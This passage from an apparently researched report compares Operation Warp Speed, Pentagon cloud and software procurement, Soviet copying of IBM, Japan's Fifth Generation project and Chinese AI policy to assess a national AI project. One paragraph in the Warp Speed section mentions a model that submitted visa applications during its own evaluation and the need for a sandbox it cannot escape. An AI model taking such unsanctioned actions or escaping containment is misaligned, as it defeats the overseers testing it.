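Pfizer finished a week before Moderna, without federal development money. It was a large company that could finance its own trials and make the vaccine in its own plants, so it evidently did not need the money to go fast. Moderna had no product on the market and relied on outside manufacturers. Warp Speed officials told GAO that the milestone payments helped Moderna's cash flow, and without them the company probably could not have run a full-size trial and prepared for mass production at the same pace.

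On these initial terms, the two deals cost the government almost the same. Moderna's April award, first 100 million doses and bonus come to about $1.96 billion, against $1.95 billion for Pfizer. In effect, the government paid Pfizer more per dose to carry its own risk. Supporting Moderna became more expensive as its trials continued, and Lalani and colleagues put federal spending on those trials at more than $1.7 billion by March 2022.

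The comparison is more useful for judging the extra effect of development money, which seems to have been small for Pfizer and probably large for Moderna. It can't show what would have happened without any state help, because Pfizer had a lot of it. Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer and priority ratings, and its partner BioNTech received $445 million from the German government. Lalani and colleagues add that the vaccine depended on licensed technology from research that US taxpayers had funded.

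Moderna's early work also predates the program. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna and government scientists settled on a design two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence, and that the first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, on 16 March 2020. Warp Speed began two months after that and contributed mostly to the large trials and the factories.

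### What they overlapped and what they kept

The companies saved time by overlapping steps. At least half began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or did the animal work alongside the trials. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, a review that might normally take six months.

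All six still gathered early safety and immune-response data from a small group before moving to thousands of people. They also kept phase 3, and Warp Speed made those trials unusually large, with 30,000 to 50,000 participants each. This made them faster. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to allow a comparison between the vaccinated group and the group that received a placebo. If half of N participants receive the placebo and a share a of them fall ill each month, the time needed to see E cases in the placebo group is

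t = 2E / (a × N)

Suppose that researchers need 150 such cases and that 0.5 percent of the placebo group falls ill each month. A trial of 30,000 people then takes two months, and a trial of 3,000 takes 20 months. The larger trial also produces more safety data. Warp Speed shortened the wait further by using disease forecasts to place trial sites where the virus was spreading.

The safety check was still thinner than usual in some ways. The first two authorizations rested on a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose, whereas a full license typically requires at least six months. The FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within about six weeks. Even a huge trial can miss rare harms. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people suffers a particular reaction, its true rate could still be about 1 in 5,000. Severe allergic reactions to the Pfizer vaccine were much rarer than that, at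 about 11 per million doses. In April 2021, federal health agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six cases of an unusual blood clot.

The program's speed added risk, but most of that risk was financial. If a vaccine had failed phase 3, the government would have thrown away the doses and nobody outside the trials would have received one.

### Three reasons to discount the success

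Warp Speed, like the Army in 1942, inherited the basic science it needed. Lalani and colleagues trace at least $337 million of federal research spending directly relevant to mRNA vaccines between 1985 and 2019, and consider this a substantial underestimate. By 2005 scientists had learned how to stop synthetic mRNA from provoking a violent immune reaction, and by 2016 they had worked out the structure of a related coronavirus's spike protein. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and attributes the two companies' success to years of earlier research as well as government support. Warp Speed's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a crash program can produce a missing scientific idea.

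Half of the portfolio was late. By late March 2021, AstraZeneca and Novavax had not yet asked the FDA for authorization, and Sanofi had not started phase 3. The government's first orders from these three companies came to $4.6 billion, though it would not necessarily have lost all of that by cancelling. A portfolio is meant to pay for some losers, so the delays are a weak objection to the program. Both protein vaccines were late, even though they used the most proven technology. A cautious official choosing a single method in May 2020 might well have picked that technology and waited much longer.

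The objection about demand is more serious, because everyone wanted a COVID-19 vaccine and a promise to buy one may have changed little. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, accept that the extra demand signal was probably limited, but argue that the contracts still settled who would buy the vaccines and how. They compare Warp Speed with a $1.5 billion commitment that several governments and the Gates Foundation made for pneumococcal vaccines in 2007. That commitment led to only one new vaccine, but manufacturers greatly increased production of existing ones. The two cases suggest that purchase commitments expand supply more reliably than they speed up invention.

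### What could carry over to AI?

Frontier AI developers already have investors and paying customers, and they build data centers before they know how good the next model will be, so a government promise to buy more of their models would probably not speed them up much. The United States also doesn't need a program to create a portfolio of approaches, since several companies are already trying different ones. A single national project would risk losing that variety.

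Public money could do more where private buyers are scarce. Warp Speed paid to expand production of glass vials and cell culture materials. An AI program could similarly share the risk of building new factories for electrical equipment or chip components if suppliers fear the boom will end. It could also promise to buy safety tests or stronger protection against model theft, which benefit the public more than they benefit any one developer. The contracts would be hard to write, because vaccine buyers could tie payment to FDA authorization, but there is no equally settled standard for a safe AI model.

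Faster visas and customs clearance, along with flexible contracts, would be easier to apply to AI. They remove obstacles that companies cannot remove themselves, and they don't require the government to control research.

Five of the six vaccine companies accepted a clause that could force them to license their technology to another manufacturer if they abandoned production. Pfizer, which had taken no development money, did not. The largest AI developers are more like Pfizer than Moderna in this respect, so the government should expect its money to buy less influence over them than it did over most of the vaccine companies.

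Overlapping work with safety tests is also harder to copy in AI. Developers can test a model while they are still training it, and preparing those tests early would save time without weakening them. But a model can act during its own evaluation, as the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications did, whereas an untested vaccine is harmless in a warehouse. Before testing began, developers would therefore need a working computer system that the model cannot get out of.

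## Why have defense cloud and software programs been slow?

Officials ran much of Operation Warp Speed outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Most defense programs follow those rules and are slow. The Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs now take just over 12 years on average to produce a first usable version, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). People who expect government control to slow AI often have this record in mind, and the cloud and software programs are the part of it closest to AI.

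### The steps of a purchase

A large purchase begins with a requirement, a document describing what the military needs. Getting the armed services and the Pentagon's leaders to agree on one can take a year or more. This step is meant to stop each service from buying things that nobody needs or that another service already has. The bigger problem is that programs then spend years building to requirements that officials wrote before design began, and GAO warns that the system may be obsolete by the time it is finished.

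The Pentagon starts work on a budget about two years before it can spend the money. The plan has to pass through the services, the defense secretary's office, the White House and Congress. This process keeps elected politicians in control of spending. If Congress is late passing the budget, a stopgap law usually forbids new programs until it does.

This schedule suits ships better than computers. If, for illustration, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew fourfold a year, a request for enough compute to match today's largest run would cover only a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. According to Legis1, GAO found in June 2026 that early budgeting also gives officials a reason to sign large contracts and commit money quickly, before another program can take it.

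Congress also divides the money into categories. Research funds are generally available for two years, procurement funds for three and operating funds for one, and a manager who uses the wrong category can break the law. These restrictions prevent officials from quietly paying for a new weapon out of the maintenance budget, for example. Software fits the categories badly, because the same engineers may write a new feature, fix an old one and keep the system running in a single week. Since 2021 Congress has let some software programs use one category for everything.

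Competition is meant to prevent favoritism and overcharging. Officials publish a request for proposals and score the bids against criteria announced in advance. They can spend months wording the request, partly because a losing company may challenge it. A company can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no fixed deadline. A protest after the award often stops work. The system relies on losing companies to expose mistakes because they have the motive and expertise to do so.

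Before a new system connects to military networks, an official has to accept the security risk in writing. Collecting the evidence for that decision can take months, and another office may want to repeat the review before it uses the same product. Staff clearances add to the wait. The last step is testing, by engineers and then by the people who will use the system. The security review and testing keep the military from relying on systems that an enemy can break into or that fail in use, but they often reveal problems when fixing them is most expensive.

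### Four years to buy cloud computing

In September 2017 the deputy secretary of defense called for the Pentagon to move faster to cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power from a company over a network. This led to a contract called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, which was to handle data ranging from public to top secret. The tender, published on 26 July 2018, offered a single company as much as $10 billion over up to ten years. The guaranteed minimum was $1 million, and the Pentagon expected to spend about $210 million in the first two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD’s Cloud Strategy and the JEDI Cloud Procurement* (2019).

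The Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier for JEDI met opposition immediately. Officials argued that one supplier would offer better prices and be cheaper to manage. Oracle protested to GAO 11 days after the tender came out, and IBM followed in October. GAO denied Oracle's protest in November, 100 days after Oracle filed it. Oracle then sued and lost in July 2019. Congress also barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on moving data to JEDI until the Pentagon had explained its plans.

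The evaluation continued during these disputes. Evaluators first eliminated bids that failed any of seven tests, then compared the rest on five technical factors and price. By April 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were left. The Pentagon had planned to announce a winner in August, but a new defense secretary, Mark Esper, began reviewing the program that month. He recused himself in October, and Microsoft won on the 25th.

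Amazon challenged the award in November. It argued that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that President Trump, who had publicly disparaged Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had improperly influenced the choice. On 13 February 2020 a judge halted the work after concluding that Amazon was likely to prove that the Pentagon had wrongly scored one part of Microsoft's bid. The Pentagon reconsidered the bids and chose Microsoft again that September. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, including its claims of political interference.

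The Pentagon cancelled the JEDI contract on 6 July 2021, saying it was long delayed and no longer met the department's needs (Nix and Capaccio 2021). *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, emphasizes the prospect of further litigation. The two explanations overlap, since the requirements had become outdated during a three-year delay.

The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which allowed several winners. In November 2021 the Pentagon invited Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to bid. It planned to award the contracts in April 2022 but postponed the awards to December, according to ITPro's *Pentagon delays awarding JWCC contract until December*. On 7 December 2022 all four companies won the right to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. The Pentagon had taken 52 months to get from the first tender to contracts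 it could use: about 15 before the award to Microsoft, 20 between that award and the cancellation, and 17 to arrange the replacement.

### What the cloud companies did meanwhile

Amazon's annual cloud revenue rose from about $26 billion in 2018 to $80 billion in 2022. Microsoft announced a partnership with OpenAI in July 2019 and by May 2020 had built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Pentagon awarded the replacement contracts.

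The supercomputer is the most useful comparison because Microsoft had both customers at the same time. It had a machine running for OpenAI within a year, while a court order kept it from working on JEDI. The jobs were still very different. OpenAI did not need a system for top secret data, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so nobody had to hold a competition.

JEDI's delay also slowed only the Pentagon, not the cloud industry. Even the Pentagon was only partly delayed, because its AI center began using an Air Force cloud program as a stand-in in 2020, as CSIS notes.

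Some of the delay came from the decision to have one winner. A losing bidder gains from a protest if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of overturning the award, V is the profit at stake and c is the cost of the case. With a 5 percent chance and $1 billion in profit, both invented for illustration, it is worth spending up to $50 million on lawyers. When every plausible bidder gets a share, each has much less to win in court. The intelligence agencies were already moving from a single cloud supplier to several, so the Pentagon had an alternative within the government to copy.

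The checks found real problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) records that two officials committed ethics violations and that staff improperly gave Amazon some of Microsoft's confidential information after the award. The inspector general considered the single-winner plan lawful and reasonable and found that the people who scored the bids had not felt pressure from above. But a claim of presidential privilege kept some witnesses from answering questions about the White House, so the office could not fully investigate Amazon's most serious allegation. Without protests and outside investigators, the Pentagon would have had its cloud sooner, but the public would have had less reason to believe the choice was honest.

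### A GPS system that never took over

In 2010 the Pentagon hired Raytheon to design new ground control software for its GPS satellites. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was due in 2016, with better protection against jamming and hacking. An earlier projection put its cost at $3.7 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026). In 2016 cost growth triggered the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to report large overruns to Congress.

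In 2017, Raytheon delivered the part of OCX, a GPS control system, used for launching satellites. The Space Force accepted the main system in July 2025, after officials had granted several waivers for unmet requirements, and then tested it with the rest of the GPS network. Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX’s GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) describes flaws across all the subsystems. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026. By then it had spent about $6.27 billion on the program, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026).

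Competition and protests had little to do with this failure. Program officials blamed technical problems, poor systems engineering and the contractor's performance. Raytheon's parent company replied that it had delivered the system and kept supporting it. GAO puts more weight on how the Pentagon organized the work. The program tried to meet a fixed list of requirements instead of delivering the most important functions first, and GAO had already warned in 2019 that unsolved problems were accumulating because the program wasn't acting on users' feedback.

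Upgrades to the old control system make GAO's explanation more convincing. Because OCX was late, the Space Force spent ten years upgrading the old system in small steps, and it now plans to keep doing so. It recently gave Lockheed Martin a $105 million contract for part of that work. Both efforts were defense purchases for the same customer and the same satellites, so procurement rules alone cannot explain why only the upgrades worked. However, adding to working software is easier than replacing it, and the old system still needs more upgrades to do everything the Pentagon wanted from OCX.

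The final tests took nine months, but they were worth the time because they showed that switching to OCX would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk.

### How much does the 12-year average show?

GAO calculates how long the Pentagon's 75 major acquisition programs take, on average, to deliver a first usable version. The 43 that have delivered one took an average of 11 years. Another 17 that have not yet delivered are expected to take more than 12 years. The average leaves out six programs that have no new delivery date after long delays, so it will probably rise further.

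These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because most of the programs are ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, which take a long time to build under any rules. They also lack a private baseline, since no company develops nuclear submarines for commercial customers. It is more informative to compare programs that used the standard process with those that used a faster one.

### Faster ways to buy

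The Pentagon has several alternatives to standard contracting. One is the "other transaction agreement," which Operation Warp Speed relied on. It lets officials negotiate terms much as a private buyer would. If they held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, they can usually go straight to production without a second competition. Losing companies have fewer grounds for protest, but some protests still succeed. In May 2018, two months before the JEDI tender, GAO upheld Oracle's protest against the use of one of these agreements for cloud services.

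Signing an agreement quickly doesn't guarantee quick delivery. The Army used other transaction agreements to have Microsoft develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. GAO reported in June 2026 that, after eight years and three attempts, the program had not delivered anything ready for operations.

The Pentagon also has a rapid route for prototypes and early production, meant to take no more than five years. It worked for the F-15EX fighter, whose main technologies were already proven when the program began. But 18 of the 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and GAO found that many struggled to finish in time. This suggests the route is poorly suited to developing frontier AI, because nobody knows in advance which abilities the next model will have. It is more promising for buying a model that already exists.

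The Pentagon created a separate acquisition pathway for software in 2020. Programs on it keep their requirements short, work closely with users and are supposed to have usable software within a year of first spending money. In March 2025 the defense secretary made this the preferred route for the software in weapon systems. Only three of the large programs that GAO surveyed for its 2026 report were using it, up from none the year before. Another 48 were trying to use modern software methods under the older processes. Three programs are too few for a meaningful average, and smaller programs outside the survey may be doing better.

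In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader overhaul. It puts managers in charge of groups of related programs so they can move effort between them, replaces a lengthy formal comparison of alternatives, and adjusts testing to each program's size and type. Congress also changed the law to favor commercial products.

Nobody has yet measured a gain in speed from these reforms. The average delivery time rose in the next annual report, but this is weak evidence about the reforms because the average mostly reflects programs that began many years earlier. The services' plans are better early evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (3 December 2026) found that the plans did not fully adopt step-by-step development or let the new managers make trade-offs, partly because the services were reluctant to give the managers that much power.

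Staff losses may also hinder the reforms. In the first half of 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, about 6 percent of its workforce, for a voluntary resignation program. One program office told GAO that it had lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them.

The Pentagon has bought frontier models much more quickly. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was an other transaction agreement. That December the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google's Gemini through a new website, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. The companies had already developed these models for other customers, so the Pentagon only had to buy access and adapt them. The speed of these purchases is therefore not evidence that the government could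 develop a model quickly.

### Would a national AI project have to follow these rules?

As long as the government is one customer among many, slow purchasing mostly hurts the government. A developer whose defense contract is delayed a year can keep training models for its other customers, just as Amazon and Microsoft kept building data centers during the JEDI dispute.

If the state owned the developer or provided most of its money, researchers would not need a tender to choose their next experiment. But the developer would still have to buy chips, buildings and electrical equipment, and a delay in those purchases would hold up training. These delays could recur, unlike the initial reorganization after a takeover. If a 100-day protest held up one essential chip order every year, the project would spend more than a quarter of its time waiting for chips, unless it had ordered well ahead.

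The government could reduce this problem by leaving an existing company in charge. For example, the Energy Department owns the Los Alamos laboratory but pays a contractor to run it, and the contractor does much of the buying. This arrangement would also let a developer keep its engineers and suppliers, though officials would still have to approve its budget and larger purchases.

A national AI project would very likely get some exemptions. Agencies can already limit competition when a need is urgent or national security requires secrecy, and they can sometimes continue work despite a protest. Congress could go further with a special law. In December 1941 it let the president set aside ordinary contract rules for the war effort, which later helped Groves choose companies without a long competition.

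Funding would be harder to exempt, because the Constitution gives Congress control over it. Congress could approve a large sum for several years at once, but it could also attach conditions, as it did with the Space Launch System. Security reviews would probably become stricter, since foreign spies would have reason to target the project.

In 1995 Congress exempted a civilian agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, from most procurement law, partly to speed up the modernization of air traffic control. Two decades later, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the agency's reforms had not achieved the expected gains in cost or modernization. The agency still had to deal with changing requirements and complicated software, as a state AI developer would.

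## What happened when states directed computing themselves?

Unlike the Pentagon, which buys its computing from private companies, the Soviet state owned the computer factories, the research institutes and almost all the customers, so it could choose one technical path for the whole country. Between 1967 and 1969 it decided to build its main line of computers around a design from the American company IBM. The Soviet machines reached users years after IBM's, and people still disagree about how much of the delay the decision caused.

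### Soviet computers before the decision

The Soviet Union started well. It built the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951, and two years later it became the third country to put a computer into serial production, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979).

The best Soviet computer design of the 1960s was the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. Until 1973, its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other mass-produced Soviet computer. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much slower than the CDC 6600, which came out in 1963–64. Its memory was slow, and its storage devices and printers were unreliable.

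Bashir Rameev's team in Penza designed the Ural-11, Ural-14 and Ural-16 as a family that shared parts and, to some extent, programs. Malinovsky writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) that the team drafted its plans a year and a half before IBM published similar ones. But Goodman describes the Urals as hard to program and badly suited to data processing, meaning routine work with records such as payrolls and stock lists.

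IBM announced its own family, System/360, in 1964. A customer could move a program from a small model to a larger one without rewriting it, and IBM had built more than 35,000 of the machines by 1970. Soviet users could not move programs this easily, because the BESM-6 handled text in units of six bits and the popular Minsk-32 in units of seven. Users also repaired and modified their own machines, so a program might not run even on another computer of the same model.

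### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet national plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers named Ryad, or "row". In January 1967 a commission of scientists and officials recommended using IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on. Soviet engineers would still design their own circuits.

Accounts differ on whether anyone objected. Malinovsky writes that the Kiev computer scientist Viktor Glushkov was the only opponent. A later chief designer of the program writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that nobody proposed an alternative. The idea may also predate the commission. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about ten years earlier.

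In October 1967 Glushkov and Rameev wrote to the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which ran the program. They warned that a design from 1963–64 would be obsolete in the 1970s and that copying it would waste the experience of Soviet engineers. They wanted a domestic design that borrowed foreign ideas selectively. The government went ahead with the program that December.

The argument reopened in 1969, but by then both sides favored a foreign model. Rameev and a deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, wanted to switch to System 4, made by the British company ICL. ICL offered full documentation and training because it hoped a Soviet partner would help it compete with IBM. The US embargo ruled out similar help from IBM. Lebedev supported the British option, as did Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who headed the Academy of Sciences' commission on computing.

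The program's general designer and its leading software specialist wanted to stay with IBM. Their colleagues had already prepared thousands of design documents, East Germany was copying the same machines, and they expected a switch to delay the program by a year or two. In December 1969 the radio industry minister, Valery Kalmykov, chose IBM. Rameev and Sulim left their posts.

Malinovsky considers this a disaster. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, replies in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the choice mattered little because the British and American systems were similar. Both men had reasons to be partial, since Malinovsky relied on Rameev's notes and Levin was defending his own work. Levin is probably right that the designs were similar, because ICL's machine came from an American competitor's version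 of the same architecture. But he gives little weight to the help ICL was offering. The choice between a domestic and a foreign design had been made in 1967, and in 1969 the ministry was deciding whether to copy with the manufacturer's cooperation or without it.

### Why copying looked rational

The best argument for IBM was its software. A computer that could run IBM's programs would give Soviet users a huge library at once. The operating systems for System/360 had taken thousands of person-years to write. In September 1969 Dorodnitsyn, who did not support the IBM option, told officials that Soviet software was at roughly the American level of 1960. Researchers at the Institute of Applied Mathematics had found that System/360 programs used one-third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet machines.

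A common architecture would let ministries share programs and let the Soviet Union divide the work with its Eastern European allies. IBM's manuals were easy to find, and Soviet bookshops sold some of them in translation. Using declassified archives, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) concluded in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* that officials also wanted quick results at low cost, partly because the state was spending heavily on new oil and gas fields in Western Siberia.

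The library was less useful than its supporters had hoped. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), many IBM programs needed more memory or disk storage than the Soviet machines had. The Soviet operating system was also not an exact copy of IBM's, so most programs needed changes before they would run. Users relied mainly on old Minsk-32 programs rewritten for the new computers.

### How far behind were the copies?

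Copying causes delay because engineers can't start until the original exists, and then they have to obtain it, understand it and redesign it for the parts they can get. The planners wanted production of the new computers, officially the Unified System or ES, to begin in 1970. According to the CIA, it began in late 1972, nearly ten years after comparable production in the West. IBM had already announced its next generation, System/370, in 1970.

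Malinovsky lists ten ES models with their nearest IBM equivalents. These are seven of them:

| ES model | First produced | IBM equivalent | First produced | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 |
| ES-1060 | 1977 | 370/158 | 1973 | 4 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 |
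| ES-1066 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 4 |

The average gap across all ten is about five years. The list matches models by nominal speed and leaves out memory, reliability and software, so the gap in usefulness was probably larger. Old models also stayed in service for a long time. In 1989 the ES-1022 still made up a quarter of the country's 13,613 general-purpose computers.

The Soviet Union was already about as far behind before it started copying. Goodman thinks the Urals, which went into production in 1965, were most similar to IBM's 1400 series, which had appeared in quantity four or five years earlier, in 1960–61. This is only one comparison between rather different machines, but it suggests that copying preserved an existing lag more than it created one.

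Copying made it almost impossible to get ahead and diverted factories from other ideas. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, defends the program but admits that new high-performance processors, which did many calculations in parallel, never got proper production facilities. Malinovsky believes the Ural line would have grown into an advanced family of computers if the state had kept supporting it. Nobody can check that, and the Urals would have had to use the same Soviet components as the copied machines.

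### Causes other than copying

The first ES models needed integrated circuits, which Soviet factories made only in small numbers until 1973, and the military took the best ones. Workers wired panels by hand that Western companies wired by machine. The CIA compared the performance of four early models with their design goals. All four missed their speed targets by 15 to 50 percent and had only about a quarter of the intended memory. The ES-1020 cost one and a half times as much as the older, more powerful Minsk-32.

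The Soviet government also underfunded its own plan. Bodrova and colleagues report that the December 1967 decree called for 24,300 computers by 1975 and 40 new factories, but the state then provided little more than a third of the intended money. The Soviet Union and its allies produced about 1,700 ES computers between 1971 and 1975, though a planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000.

Common state ownership did not make the ministries cooperate. The radio ministry built the ES computers but depended on the electronics ministry for circuits, which arrived six to eight months late. A third ministry, which made instruments and had its own computer program, received six ES-1020s in 1972 but put none into operation, partly because the radio ministry had delivered them without software. When Sulim tried to merge existing institutes into one research center for the new family, their directors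 refused because they were busy with their own computers and feared losing their independence. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov also blame departmental interests for the original decision.

The US embargo slowed everything down, though it is hard to say by how much. According to Rameev's notes of the December 1969 meeting, Kalmykov listed the lack of any System/360 machines as a drawback of the IBM option. The CIA, however, believed that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired some in the 1960s. Levin recalls that his institute got its first one, a second-hand machine, running in 1971. But the Soviet Union also bought or smuggled in a good deal of Western equipment, including whole circuit-board factories.

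The lack of demanding customers may have mattered as much as any of this. American companies often improved their computers because business customers asked for better ones, and companies that ignored them lost sales. Soviet factories worked to meet the state plan instead. In 1971 the Soviet computer industry exceeded its production target by 14 percent, measured in rubles, but made only 5 of the 20 ES-1020s planned. Levin remembers that hardly any potential users could name a task that urgently needed a computer.

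Other countries that copied IBM did better than the Soviet Union, which is the best evidence that copying was not the main problem. East Germany's ES-1040 was reliable, and the CIA thought it might run IBM programs directly. East German engineers had spent at least 7,000 person-years on a much closer copy, and they had better access to West German parts and expertise. Private companies did better still. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan sold computers that ran IBM's software. According to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by 1984 all three were using an advanced type of chip, also found in IBM's largest machines, that Soviet industry had yet to mass-produce.

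### Japan's ten-year plan

Japan's government wanted to do more than keep up with IBM, so in 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by engineers on loan from electronics companies, and spent more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

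The project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules, rather than every step of a calculation, and the computer works out what follows from them. If it is told that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. MITI's researchers wanted machines that could make at least 100 million such inferences a second by spreading the work across many processors. They hoped these machines would understand ordinary language, translate it and give expert advice.

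The engineers built working machines with up to 512 processors and an operating system to run them. They also made lasting contributions to the theory of parallel programming. But they did not reach their most ambitious goals for language and reasoning. Almost nobody wanted to buy the result, and in 1992 MITI offered the software to anyone for free.

Ten years was a long time to stay with one design. Ordinary microprocessors were improving quickly, and they ran software that people already used. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, a special machine that starts out ten times as fast loses its advantage in less than seven years. The project revised its programming language and hardware, but it never gave up logic programming. In 1986, four years into the plan, researchers elsewhere popularized a better way to train neural networks, the approach that today's frontier models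 use.

MITI can't fairly be blamed for not foreseeing this in 1982, when many experts thought logic was the most promising route to AI. Its goals were probably unreachable by any method with the computers of the time. The US Defense Department spent about $1 billion on AI and advanced computing between 1983 and 1993, largely in response to Japan, and did not achieve machine intelligence either. The Japanese project was also small compared with what the country's electronics companies spent on research, and those companies kept selling ordinary computers. Its failure therefore did much less damage than a Soviet mistake could, because the Soviet state also controlled the alternatives.

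### Who builds frontier AI in China?

China is the most relevant current case, because its government directs much of the economy and has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Yet private companies train most of China's best models. They include the large internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the startup Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Some developers have state investors. Zhipu, for example, took money from several city governments in 2025.

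In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model announced at the time. Private companies have since overtaken the academy, including Zhipu and Moonshot, which researchers who had worked on Wu Dao founded or led. State funding therefore did more to train people than to create a lasting national champion.

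China's government mostly supplies resources that developers need whichever methods they use. It finances chip factories, including through a 344 billion yuan fund (about $47 billion) set up in 2024. It has planned data center hubs in regions with cheap power, and some cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of compute. Developers largely choose their own algorithms, though they must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public.

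The Chinese state interferes most with AI developers' technical decisions in the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had just become famous for R1, a reasoning model it released in January. The newspaper's sources said DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model, which is less demanding. R2 missed a planned launch in May.

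The report relied on unnamed sources and also attributed the delay to slow data labeling. According to earlier press reports, DeepSeek's founder was unhappy with the model's performance. The pressure to use Huawei chips plausibly delayed the company by some months, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the other causes. DeepSeek would have been short of chips even without pressure from Beijing, because the United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's best ones since 2022.

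Later evidence is mixed. Huawei had already reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own chips, and in January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said was trained entirely on Huawei hardware. So training on Chinese chips is possible, at least for teams that have prepared for it. DeepSeek released improved versions of an older model in the second half of 2025 and a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. V4 supports Huawei chips, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek has solved the training problem, since running a finished model is easier than training one.

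The government increased the pressure in September 2025, when regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Developers lose time now, but the government may consider that worthwhile because Chinese chipmakers gain demanding customers, which Soviet factories never had, and the country becomes less exposed to American export controls.

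### The price of choosing one method

A simple model helps explain when a state should commit to a method before anyone knows which is best. Suppose that independent groups trying several methods would reach some capability after time T. A directed project works s times as fast if it picks the right method, which it does with probability p. If it picks the wrong one, it loses d years before changing course. On average it then takes

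T / s + (1 − p) × d

Suppose T is five years, s is 1.25 and p is 50 percent. Concentration saves a year, so the project breaks even on average if it takes two years to recognize and drop a bad method. If it takes ten, the project finishes on average four years later than the independent groups would have. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why being able to change course can matter more than a bigger budget. A project can also raise p by funding several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did with its routes to bomb material. This reduces concentration, and it works only if managers are willing to close the losing routes.

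A state takes less risk when it chooses a good method that somebody else has already found. Copying IBM was a reasonable way for a country with poor software to catch up, and it might have worked much better with good components and help from ICL. An American national AI project would start at the frontier, with nobody ahead to copy.

A government directing frontier AI today would know more than MITI did in 1982. Developers have built frontier models from large neural networks for several years, and almost any likely successor will need chips and electricity. The government could therefore pay for more of both without predicting which algorithm will work best. Training methods are much less settled. If officials chose one for the whole country, they would be taking a risk that private developers now spread among themselves.

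## How much would merging the AI developers' computers, data and teams gain?

A government that merged the AI developers could pool what they already have before choosing a training method for them. The resulting gain in computing power is fairly easy to estimate. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

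### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

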